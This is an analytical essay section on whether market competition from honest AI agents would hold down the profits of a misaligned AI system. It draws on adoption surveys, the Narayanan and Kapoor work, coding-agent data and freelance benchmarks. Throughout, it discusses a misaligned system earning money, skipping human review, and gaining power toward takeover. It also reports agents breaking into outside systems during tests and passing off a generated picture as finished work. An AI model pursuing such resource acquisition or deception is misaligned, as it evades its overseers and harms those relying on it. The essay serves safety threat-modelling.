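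The competition argument also depends on which ability jumps. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons were cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same explosive power, so a sudden rise in destructive power came without a clear commercial advantage. Measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting small and doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. A dangerous skill such as breaking into computers could therefore jump even if the overall usefulness of AI agents rose smoothly, and people could not predict the jump from the number of agents at work.

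### What selection does to the base rate

The researchers say that 32 per cent is at best an upper bound on the chance that an ordinary technology will make a large jump. They looked for abrupt advances, so their sample contains a larger share of them than would be found among technologies in general.

Nuño Sempere used a less selective list in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, read briefly about each, and judged that 12 (24 per cent) had made a big jump. He assumed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, which leaves 4 in 50, or roughly 10 per cent after rounding up. AI Impacts had already studied eight items on his list and confirmed big jumps in three. Sempere had considered nearly all eight plausible, so this fits his assumption reasonably well, though eight cases are very few. He warns that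 his interest in the subject may have led him to see too many jumps.

For AI he raised the estimate to about 30 per cent, and he put the chance of a jump at perhaps 2 per cent a year if AI is the kind of technology that jumps at all. He admits he didn't reach these numbers in a principled way. Taken at face value, they imply a chance of about 5 per cent that AI will make a large and robust jump in a given decade.

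This is less reassuring than it sounds, because "large" here means a century of progress. Grace describes progress in computer chess as so smooth that a point four years ahead of the trend is eye-catching. If the capability window is four years long, a jump of that size would use up all of it. Four years matters to a firm deciding when to adopt AI agents, even if it is negligible in a study of centuries of shipbuilding.

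A commenter on Sempere's post considered a hypothetical secret US AI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, run for five years. It would have cost about $1 trillion, or 10,000 times the roughly $100 million that leading AI projects cost at the time. Yet the computing power behind the largest AI systems was growing so fast that this spending would have put the programme a little under four years ahead. The commenter thought such a programme infeasible, and mentioned it as a reason to doubt that AI would make a large jump. It bears on the timing premise because even an advance this large would fall short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a moderate jump.

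Another reader objected that progress can look continuous to a few specialists and abrupt to everyone else, and asked whether the Aztecs would have seen progress in large ships as continuous. Similarly, if an AI company kept its steadily improving models for internal use, its progress would later look abrupt to everyone else.

Progress may also speed up after a jump. Grace found 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, owners of older agents would fall behind at the jump and then keep falling behind faster than before.

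### From a working machine to common use

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Their central analogy is the electric motor. Working motors existed in the 1880s, but factories did not become much more productive until the 1920s. Motors supplied about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and roughly half by 1920.

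Factory owners could buy electric motors long before they could make good use of them. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else. In an interview published by the technology company O'Reilly, Narayanan points out that early electrification brought little advantage. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. But that meant redesigning the building and retraining the staff, and an owner whose old factory still made money had good reason to wait.

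Computers and the internet spread faster, but still took years to reach half of American households. In census surveys, 8 per cent of households had a computer in 1984 and 51 per cent had one in 2000. Home internet access rose from 18 per cent in 1997 to 55 per cent in 2003. The internet had the advantage that many households already owned a computer.

These shares count different things, so they don't give a single adoption lag. A household that bought a computer for games counts as an adopter, and so does a factory that put an electric motor on an old shaft and changed little else. Prices fall when sellers can do the work more cheaply, which may happen long after most of them have bought the machine.

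### How fast generative AI spread among individuals

Generative AI, which produces text, pictures and computer code on request, reached individuals faster than personal computers did. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, cite an estimate that 40 per cent of American adults were using it within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20 per cent. But computers cost far more than chatbots, many of which are free. The slides also put generative AI's share of working hours at only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent, and most people who had adopted it used it rarely.

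In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their follow-up essay, Narayanan and Kapoor criticise a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months. They attribute the early rise to curious people trying a much-discussed product, and note that ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users a year later. They also cite a survey in which a majority of American doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 per cent between 2023 and 2024.

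ChatGPT's "thinking" models reason at length before answering. Almost a year after they came out, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that people are slow to adopt new abilities. But use of the thinking models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches between models automatically. This suggests that a developer can sometimes remove the delay by changing a default setting, without users having to learn anything.

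These figures all come from 2025 or earlier and mostly concern people asking a chatbot for help. They are better evidence of how quickly people change their habits than of how quickly firms can deploy AI agents.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI ability to its effects into four stages. Researchers improve a model, companies build products with it, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage can go only so fast, and the last is often the slowest because nobody can complete it alone. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious.

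A better model does little to speed up the later stages. Narayanan and Kapoor repeatedly find that AI helps with parts of a job that earlier technology had already made fast, while regulation and other outside constraints hold up the rest. In some fields, making work cheaper may just lead people to do more of it. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write twice as many documents, neither is better off and clients still pay for the whole dispute. A court full of AI-written documents would look like a crowded market even though litigation cost no less.

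They find slow adoption reassuring. They argue that AI does its good and its harm when people deploy it, so society has time to respond and doesn't "have to fret as much about the speed of capability development". They don't expect capability to stall, and they forecast gradual effects even if models keep improving rapidly.

Rapid improvement with slow adoption is the worst combination for the timing premise, because a dangerous system can then arrive while prices are still close to what people charge. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that developers need experience from widespread use to make further progress, and if they are right, the premise is safe. But someone who accepts only that firms are slow to change has a reason to doubt that AI agents will crowd markets before a dangerous system appears.

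Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes them as expecting people to remain in control and a growing share of jobs to consist of working with and controlling AI. This supervision would make honest agents safer, but its cost would also leave a misaligned system more room to profit. Suppose an honest firm spends $5 on computing power for a small software job and $10 on a person to check it. Competition can then push the price down only to about $15. A misaligned system that skips the checking and still satisfies its customers triples its money on every job. At that rate, $1,000 becomes $1 billion in 13 cycles of work, compared with 145 if the price were $5.50.

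### Whether an AI needs adoption to gain power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, meaning what an AI can do, from power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an essay on the dispute, highlights their diagram of this distinction. People who fear superintelligence assume almost automatically that more capable models are more powerful, so they concentrate on keeping control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI gains power only if people and institutions give it access to money, machinery and decisions. In their view, if that happens slowly, the first dangerous misaligned system will also take longer to appear.

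The argument that slow adoption delays danger is most convincing for takeover. A system that could design a weapon still needs somebody to build it, and one that could run a country's electricity grid can't do so while the operators keep it disconnected. Slow adoption would then delay both the crowding of markets with AI agents and the most serious danger. Profit and the rivalry between the United States and China would speed up adoption, since a company or government that fears falling behind may give AI systems access before it has good controls.

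The reply is much weaker for unauthorised harmful action, which may need only an internet connection and a badly protected server. For self-sustaining operation, its strength is somewhere in between. A system that sells its work needs customers, but the customers don't have to adopt AI. Someone who orders a small program from a freelancer online pays for a program that works and may never learn who wrote it. So the conditions that favour a misaligned seller can exist before markets are crowded with AI agents, since buyers already purchase finished work while rival firms are still deciding how to use agents.

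Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis may be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They doubt that such self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the AI. But a company could greatly improve its models before meeting those obstacles, which would also delay its customers.

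### How far an agent resembles an electric motor

A firm that has got one AI agent to do a job well can run a hundred more if it can pay for the computing power, whereas a factory that wanted a hundred electric motors had to buy every one, and each took metal and labour to make. Many firms can also buy agents through accounts they already have with a software supplier, much as households with a computer could add the internet.

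Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI reaches users unusually fast. In the 1990s, people learned to use the internet while they waited for cheaper computers, faster connections and more websites. New AI abilities arrive in products immediately. Yet they think removing this delay has probably sped up adoption only slightly, because people still have to change their habits and organisations still have to change how they work. Similarly, according to an O'Reilly article, companies often treat AI as a choice of supplier when the value lies in using it throughout their ordinary work.

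Electrification shows that a long delay can follow the purchase of a new technology. An agent may avoid some of that delay if it can take the place of a human contractor. A firm that already sends small software jobs to outsiders has a written request, a way to test the result and a way to pay, so it could send the same request to an agent without reorganizing. But an agent that settles insurance claims needs access to records, rules about what it may approve, and someone to answer for its mistakes.

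Markets can also become crowded with agents before most firms adopt them. A factory owner who had mastered electric motors could not supply the whole country without building more factories, so older factories stayed in business for years. A software firm that has mastered agents can expand much faster, and a few dozen such firms might bring down the price of small software jobs while most of their competitors were still deciding whether to use agents. The relevant adoption lag in such a market is the time enough independent sellers need to learn the work, which could be far shorter than the forty years electrification took. New firms could shorten it further because they have no old way of working to give up. But in medicine or auditing, a new firm also needs licences and clients' trust, which it cannot get faster by copying software.

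## Surveys of how many firms use AI agents

Several organisations surveyed firms about AI in 2026, and their figures range from 15 to 86 per cent. Much of the spread comes from differences in what they counted. A firm counts as using AI if one employee asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter. It may say it is deploying agents when it is testing a single agent on expense claims, and scaling them when they handle routine work for a whole department. Only a firm that is scaling agents could do much to limit a misaligned system's profits, but the survey with by far the largest sample counts any use of AI.

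### The Census Bureau's count of firms

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers about 1.2 million businesses, split into six groups. The Bureau surveys a different group every two weeks, so it contacts each business once every 12 weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) puts the response rate at around 10 per cent from November 2025 to February 2026, with some 117,000 businesses responding.

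The U.S. Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the question originally covered AI used "in producing goods or services", not simple tasks such as drafting emails. In November 2025 the Bureau widened it to AI used in any business function. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note published by the Federal Reserve, reports that with the new wording, the share of manufacturers reporting AI use jumped by 7.5 percentage points, to about 12 per cent, and the share of professional services firms by 10.6 points, to about 33 per cent. AI use inside those firms may have changed little, so the old and new figures should not be read as a single trend.

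Under the new wording, the share of businesses using AI has grown steadily, by about two fifths in eleven months. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page that tracks the Census data, puts it at 17.3 per cent for the first half of November 2025 and 24.6 per cent for the two weeks to 4 October 2026. It was just over 21 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed, and 22 per cent in July.

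Large firms are much more likely to use AI than smaller ones. The programmer Simon Willison charted the Census Bureau's figures by firm size after its release of 22 October. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 23.8 per cent of those with 20 to 49. Both figures are averages over six surveys.

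Neither of the Bureau's regular questions separates agents from other AI. The old wording listed "virtual agents" as an example of AI, alongside voice recognition and machine learning. A firm that runs a thousand agents and a firm that only used a chatbot to write a slogan would both answer yes.

The Bureau added more detailed questions over the winter of 2025–26, and the answers suggest that most firms using AI used it for office work that adds no competitor to any market. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 per cent of the businesses using AI did so in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it only to help people with their tasks, and AI had reduced employment at only 2 per cent of firms. Workers used generative AI mainly for writing and editing, then for finding information and analysing documents. Even among firms that had replaced some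 tasks with AI, Bonney and colleagues found that 71 per cent had replaced only a small number.

The Census figures could also miss some of the competitors that matter most. The survey covers only businesses with employees, so it leaves out a programmer who works alone and runs 20 agents. Someone who starts a business to sell agents' work has little reason to hire anyone, at least at first. If there were many such sellers, they could lower the price of small software jobs without appearing in the figures.

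### Counting firms and counting workers

Allen compares the Census result with two other surveys from late 2025. The Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta sends to executives, implies that 78 per cent of the labour force worked at firms that used AI in November. The Census figure at that time was about 18 per cent of firms. The Real-Time Population Survey, which questions individuals, found that 41 per cent of workers used generative AI at work and 12 per cent used it there daily.

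An AI adoption rate weighted by employment can be far higher than the share of firms that use AI. For example, an economy might have 99 shops that employ five people each and one bank that employs 500. If only the bank uses AI, 1 per cent of firms use it, but about half of all workers have an employer that does. The American economy has a milder version of this imbalance, as firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 per cent of all firms but employ 56 per cent of the workforce. These firms are also the most likely to use AI.

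Allen thinks such differences in sampling and counting are probably the main reason for the gap. Census Bureau data suggest that weighting explains a smaller part of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that weighting the Census answers by employment raises the share from 18 to 32 per cent. That still leaves 46 points between the Census result and the Atlanta Fed's, even though both now describe the share of workers at firms with AI.

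Allen offers other possible reasons. Senior executives may feel pressure to say their companies use AI because investors and boards now expect it. Businesses that remember the old Census question may still think the Bureau is asking only about substantial uses. Around a tenth of Census respondents also said they did not know whether their business used AI. It is hard to tell how much each of these contributes, but the lower figures are probably a better guide to how common serious use is.

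*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a larger survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week. An agent doing a share of a company's work would run for much longer than that, whether or not an executive was using it.

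### Trying agents and scaling them

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an online survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, which ran from 4 May to 8 June and covered 1,719 people in 97 countries. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of world output. It defined agents as AI systems built on foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots) that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. It asked respondents how far their organisation was using agents in each part of the business.

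Forty per cent of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said they were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among organisations below that revenue level, the share was unchanged at 22 per cent.

One function is enough for an organisation to count towards the 40 per cent, so the figure is a poor measure of how much of an organisation's work agents do. Across the whole sample, no more than 12 per cent of respondents were scaling agents in any one function. The shares were highest in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. Among respondents at technology companies, 31 per cent were scaling agents in software engineering. This unevenness matters for the competition argument because the market for small software jobs could fill with agents while most other markets have hardly any.

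The accounting and consulting firm KPMG gives a higher figure. In its survey of American executives for the third quarter of 2026, it says that the share "reporting deployment of AI agents" rose from 53 to 62 per cent in a quarter. Further down the same page, KPMG describes the 62 per cent as organisations "currently building, testing, or deploying AI agents", so a company still building its first agent would count.

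McKinsey's figure for large organisations depends heavily on what counts as using agents. In its survey, 40 per cent were scaling agents, another 17 per cent were piloting them and 16 per cent were experimenting. The total is 57 per cent with pilots included and 73 per cent with experiments as well. KPMG's 62 per cent falls between these totals, so the two surveys may reflect similar levels of use.

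KPMG also leaves out small firms. Its sample for the second quarter was 204 leaders of American organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion. Even if respondents were drawn at random from all large companies, two samples of about 200 could differ by nearly ten points without any real change, so a rise of nine points in a quarter could be partly or wholly chance. The longer trend is much clearer. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) put deployment at 12 per cent in 2024, and its *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) put it above 50 per cent by June 2026.

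Deloitte, another consulting firm, surveyed 501 American leaders between April and June 2026, all directly involved in their organisation's plans for agents. Only organisations that were at least piloting agents could take part. Deloitte reports that 42 per cent of them were testing a small number of agents or had a few in use, 43 per cent were expanding them across functions, and 15 per cent had many agents working together at scale. If half of all companies were at least piloting agents, for example, the 15 per cent would be 7.5 per cent of all companies.

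Deloitte's interviews help explain why so few had reached that stage. Many organisations were adding agents to their existing processes instead of redesigning the work, because they needed quick returns to justify the cost. An architect at a healthcare company said that redesign was too expensive. Factory owners who attached an electric motor to the old overhead shaft made a similar choice, and most of them waited decades for the larger benefits. Only about a fifth of Deloitte's respondents said their business processes were ready for agents.

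Small businesses are harder to judge. Between 10 and 24 August 2026, the bank Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small firms. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of them used AI, more than three times the Census figure for all businesses, so these owners are clearly unusual. Even so, The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that only 18 per cent, apparently of the owners who use AI, used "agentic AI". Another 54 per cent used AI features in software they already had, a category that included a product called QuickBooks AI Agents. The 18 per cent could therefore exclude an owner who has an agent doing the bookkeeping.

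The table sets the results side by side.

| Survey | Who answered | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, September–October 2026 (Kent Applied) | US businesses with employees | Any use of AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 (Tinkoff and colleagues) | People at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% |
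| McKinsey, May–June 2026 (Tinkoff and colleagues) | People at smaller organisations | Scaling agents in at least one function | 22% |
| KPMG, third quarter of 2026 | US executives | Building, testing or deploying agents | 62% |
| Deloitte, April–June 2026 | US leaders at organisations at least piloting agents | Many agents working together at scale | 15% |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 (The Tribune) | Graduates of its small-business programme who use AI | Using agentic AI | 18% |

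McKinsey, KPMG and Deloitte publish these surveys and also sell help with adopting AI, so they benefit from figures that make hesitant executives feel left behind. They also publish discouraging results, such as the lack of readiness in Deloitte's survey, so there is no strong reason to think they invent the encouraging ones. But when a company can choose whether its headline says "testing" or "deploying", it is sensible to check what respondents were asked.

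Respondents' forecasts deserve more caution than their reports of current use. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 per cent expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14 per cent said that it had. Census respondents were more accurate on the simpler question of whether they would be using AI in six months. TechInformed, reporting on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, says that just over 20 per cent of businesses in late 2025 expected to be, and just over 21 per cent were. Deloitte's respondents faced a harder question than the Census one when 61 per cent of them said that most of their agents would be largely autonomous within four years.

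### How much agents may decide alone

An agent that needs a person's approval for every decision can work only as fast as that person, and the cost of checking keeps prices well above the cost of computing power. The competition argument therefore depends on how much freedom firms give their agents as well as how many firms have them.

Most firms seem to give their AI agents little autonomy. HFS Research (2026), in a report hosted by the IT company Infosys, describes most large firms as "scaling agent activity, not autonomy". Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian IT company, reports that about 10 per cent of organisations let agents make decisions without human approval across several functions. Gulf News' *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* cites a survey of chief data officers in which 11 per cent thought autonomous agents were ready for sensitive areas such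 as hiring and regulatory compliance. Only 5 per cent could fully trace the decisions of the agents they had in use. About half of the organisations in KPMG's survey had listed high-risk situations in which AI may not decide alone.

That last description fits McKinsey's and KPMG's figures well. A company can double the number of tasks it gives to agents without changing who signs off on the results. It would then report more scaling each year, but its costs would fall much less than one would expect from the number of agents.

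The technology publication VentureBeat asked survey respondents whether their organisations let AI agents change live software or systems after automated tests alone, with no human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 56 per cent of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents allowed some such changes in August 2026 or were preparing to allow them within a year, down from 75 per cent in July. Over the same month, the share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 per cent.

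The 56 per cent in August consists of 32 per cent of companies that already allowed unreviewed changes, for specific low-risk agents or types of change, and 24 per cent that were building towards it. The fall from July doesn't establish that agents had less freedom, because a company that dropped its plans would lower the total as much as one that withdrew a permission.

VentureBeat also recruited a different group of respondents for each survey, from readers and panel members who chose to take part. More than half of the 140 August respondents were final decision-makers on buying AI, compared with 44 per cent in July. Plumb checked whether this explained the fall and found a larger fall among final decision-makers alone, from 88 to 61 per cent. That makes it more likely that VentureBeat's readers changed their minds, though they may not be typical of companies in general.

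The fall followed widely reported incidents in July, in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests, but the survey does not show why it happened. Respondents also had more ordinary reasons for doubt. Among those whose organisations test AI before releasing it, 61 per cent said that an agent or other AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers in the past year. If the incidents caused the fall, that would complicate the timing premise, because early misbehaviour by a few systems would slow the spread of all agents, including the honest ones that are supposed to provide the competition.

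Answers about autonomy can also become more favourable within months. PYMNTS (2026), a news and research company, found that 98.3 per cent of chief product officers at large firms refused to give agents meaningful autonomy in August 2025, but only 63.3 per cent refused that November. Executives were probably reporting how they felt about an unfamiliar technology, since firms' rules are unlikely to have changed so quickly. Any single month's result is therefore a poor basis for predicting when agents will work without supervision.

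### From the share of firms to the state of a market

Surveys are good evidence of how widely firms use AI agents. They make it fairly certain that a substantial minority of large companies have moved past trials, and that adoption is further along in software and IT than in most other work. But a market is crowded only if many separately controlled agents of comparable ability sell the same thing, and the share of firms with agents can be a misleading guide to that.

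The share of firms that use AI agents can be a poor measure of how much competition the agents add to a market. Suppose 1,000 companies sell small software jobs for $100 each, and 40 per cent of them say in a survey that they are scaling agents. If all 400 use the agents to answer customers' emails while people still write the programs, the price could stay near $100. If only 30 companies, or 3 per cent, use agents, but those agents write and test the programs and the companies can accept almost unlimited orders, competition among the 30 independent sellers could be enough to bring the price close to the cost of computing power.

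It is just as hard to tell from these results how capable the agents are, because a firm that deployed an agent in 2025 and never updated it counts the same as one using the newest model. The answers also don't show how many of the firms depend on one supplier. If 400 companies rent the same agent service, none of them can charge much less than the supplier charges them, so the supplier could keep the price of the work high.

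The McKinsey survey question that comes closest to measuring competition is about software purchases. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. Those decisions take customers away from software sellers and so put pressure on prices. However, a company that cancelled one small subscription counts as much as one that replaced its whole accounting system, and McKinsey did not ask what happened to prices.

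In 2026, 37 per cent of McKinsey's respondents credited AI with at least some improvement in their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. This could mean that agents achieve little, or that firms save money with agents but have to pass the savings on to customers, as happens in a crowded market.

Productivity is easier to interpret, because competition doesn't remove a gain in output per worker. Nine in ten of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey said AI had made no difference to productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. This makes it unlikely that agents had taken over much of the work in many markets by early 2026, though they may have done so in a few. Identifying those few takes evidence from inside a single market, such as usage logs and transaction records.

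## Markets where AI agents already work, trade and sell

A misaligned AI that needed money would probably look first for work it could sell over the internet without a licence or physical workplace. Software, online freelance projects, financial and cryptocurrency trading, prediction markets and online shops all fit that description, and AI agents are active in all of them. Those agents would hold down a misaligned system's profits only if they were numerous, about as capable as it is, separately controlled, and selling the same thing.

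### Software

Agents do more work in software than in any other field. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classifies nearly a million actions, such as running a program or sending a message, taken by agents using Claude, the company's AI model. Software engineering accounted for almost half of them, and sales, finance and e-commerce for no more than a few per cent each. The figures probably exaggerate the gap, because a coding agent may edit files many times to finish one job. They also cover only one supplier, around the start of 2026.

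Coding agents often leave a mark on the changes they propose to public programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so outsiders can count these changes, which are called pull requests. Amplifying's online tracker, *Coding Agents*, lists about 690,000 marked pull requests from six agent products in one week. Of nearly 8,000 recent public pull requests, 17.4 per cent carried an agent's mark. Three quarters of the marked ones came from Anthropic's Claude Code.

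The people who rent Claude Code can compete with each other. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on sessions from about 235,000 of them between October 2025 and April 2026. Many people therefore use coding agents, though a large share of them depend on Anthropic.

In a typical coding session, people still made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. Anthropic's figures exclude agents that run without a person in the conversation, which it says are a substantial share of activity, so coding agents as a whole are probably more independent than this.

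People also give agents more freedom as they get used to them. Newcomers to Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40 per cent. The same model can also work more independently in one product than in another. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that a typical conversation producing a blog post or article took 13 rounds of discussion in its chat products but only one human instruction in Claude Code.

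### What the extra code costs and achieves

Agents must replace most of the human time that goes into software to push its price down to the cost of computing power. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. The company paid for as much AI as they wanted. By April 2026, AI was writing about 90 per cent of pull requests, and the average developer produced 44.3 a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

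Not all of that increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with co-workers' output in the same months. Their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two other statistical methods put the average gain at only 14 and 18 per cent, and neither result was clearly different from no effect. The researchers think those methods understate a benefit that grows with practice. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable place to use AI, so its results are closer to an upper limit than to an industry average.

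The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. By the end, that was about $19 per pull request. If a developer costs the company $15,000 a month, a pull request would have cost about $708 in wages at the old rate of output. At the new rate, it would cost $339 in wages and $19 in AI, or $358 in total. That is about half the old cost, but still more than 18 times the AI spending per pull request.

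A misaligned system could undercut this company and still make a large profit, but only if it could manage without the developers, who decide what to build and correct mistakes. If agents can't yet do that work, the misaligned system would need developers just as its rivals do. Companies may still keep people involved out of caution even if agents can do it.

The company's experience suggests that some of this caution fades as reviewers' workloads grow. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, although He and colleagues warn that this is a crude measure of quality. A firm that insists on human checking when agents write a tenth of its code may give up much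 of that checking when they write nearly all of it.

New companies may be able to lower their costs more with AI than old ones can. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in codebases begun since 2022 and by about 12 per cent in older ones, where the gain could have been chance. The newer codebases also used more modern technology, so their age may not be the reason for the larger gain.

More code doesn't necessarily mean more software that people want. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compares each one who adopted AI with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier. Developers who used every type of AI tool, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, saved 180 per cent more changes to their code and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but released only 30 per cent more finished versions.

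Demirer and colleagues think human work at later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release, holds output back. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra AI is a poor replacement for missing human work. If the two start out equally important at one stage of production, output is

[½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³]^(−1/3)

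where 1 is the starting amount of each. Tripling the AI's contribution while human effort stays the same raises output by 24 per cent, and an unlimited amount of AI raises it by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, but the pattern explains how a huge increase in code can produce a small increase in releases. It would change if agents took over the human stages too.

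Demirer and colleagues looked at four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased at any of the four. A growing share attract almost no users, either because the apps are poor or because people don't discover them. Sellers without customers put little pressure on other sellers' prices. A misaligned system selling its own app would also struggle to get noticed, so it would probably do better selling work to someone who had already asked for it.

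### How close the leading agents are

Competing agents from different companies can be very close in ability. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of 122 long professional tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with 45.9 per cent and Hunyuan Hy4 ranks sixth with 41 per cent. The top six agents come from five developers. The gap between first and sixth is about six tasks, which is too few to be sure which agent is better.

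Agents with similar scores can differ greatly in cost. Claude Opus 5.5 produced 21.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process) to pass 43.4 per cent of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra produced 5.1 million to pass 42.6 per cent. Developers charge different amounts per token, so the cost gap may be larger or smaller than this roughly fourfold gap in tokens. If costs did differ fourfold, the cheaper agent could earn a large profit at a price that barely covered the other's costs.

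The close scores at the top are good evidence that customers can choose between comparable suppliers, but weaker evidence about the agents already in use, because those may run on older models.

### Online freelance projects

A misaligned system might earn its first thousand dollars from small software jobs, and freelance websites are the closest thing to a market for them. On Upwork, one of the largest, clients describe a project and choose among people who offer to do it. The *Remote Labor Index* measures how often AI agents could do such projects on their own. It contains 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed, including architectural plans, animated advertisements, data analysis and web apps. People compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

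The original *Remote Labor Index* (2025) reported that the best agents succeeded on less than 3 per cent of projects. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 per cent. Developers have released stronger models since, so the best rate is probably higher now.

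Agents from different developers were much less evenly matched on freelance projects than on Snorkel AI's tasks. Clients would have accepted Fable 5's work about two and a half times as often as GPT-5.5's. If the misaligned system had a similar lead, its rivals could compete for only some of the projects it could do.

But even Fable 5 would have earned little as a freelancer. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives an average project price of $632.60, and the Center for AI Safety let agents spend up to $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The table shows what an agent would earn per attempt if it tried every project, was paid only for acceptable work, and succeeded equally often on cheap and expensive projects.

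| Model | Acceptable work | Average income per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |

The agents often spent less than the limit, so some might have made a small profit. But half of the projects sold for $200 or less, and an agent that succeeded mostly on those would have earned much less than the table suggests. An agent that could predict which projects it was likely to complete could do far better by taking only those.

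AI has trouble judging when work is good enough. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to inspect finished files and decide whether a client would accept them. It passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25 per cent, so at least 65 per cent of the work it passed was not good enough. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom with an attractive picture that was supposed to show the model but had been made with an image generator.

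The test also leaves out parts of freelance work that may be harder for agents. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes projects that need direct contact with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect higher scores to mean more useful AI, but point out that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. A real client may change the request halfway through or not know what to ask for.

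These results make it unlikely that independent agents crowd the whole freelance market. Agents may be common in a few categories, such as simple web apps, where their success rate could be much higher than average. The low average success rate also limits what a misaligned system could earn now. The competition argument could fail if a future system can suddenly do most of these projects while its rivals can do only a small share, because it could still charge human prices for the projects its rivals can't do.

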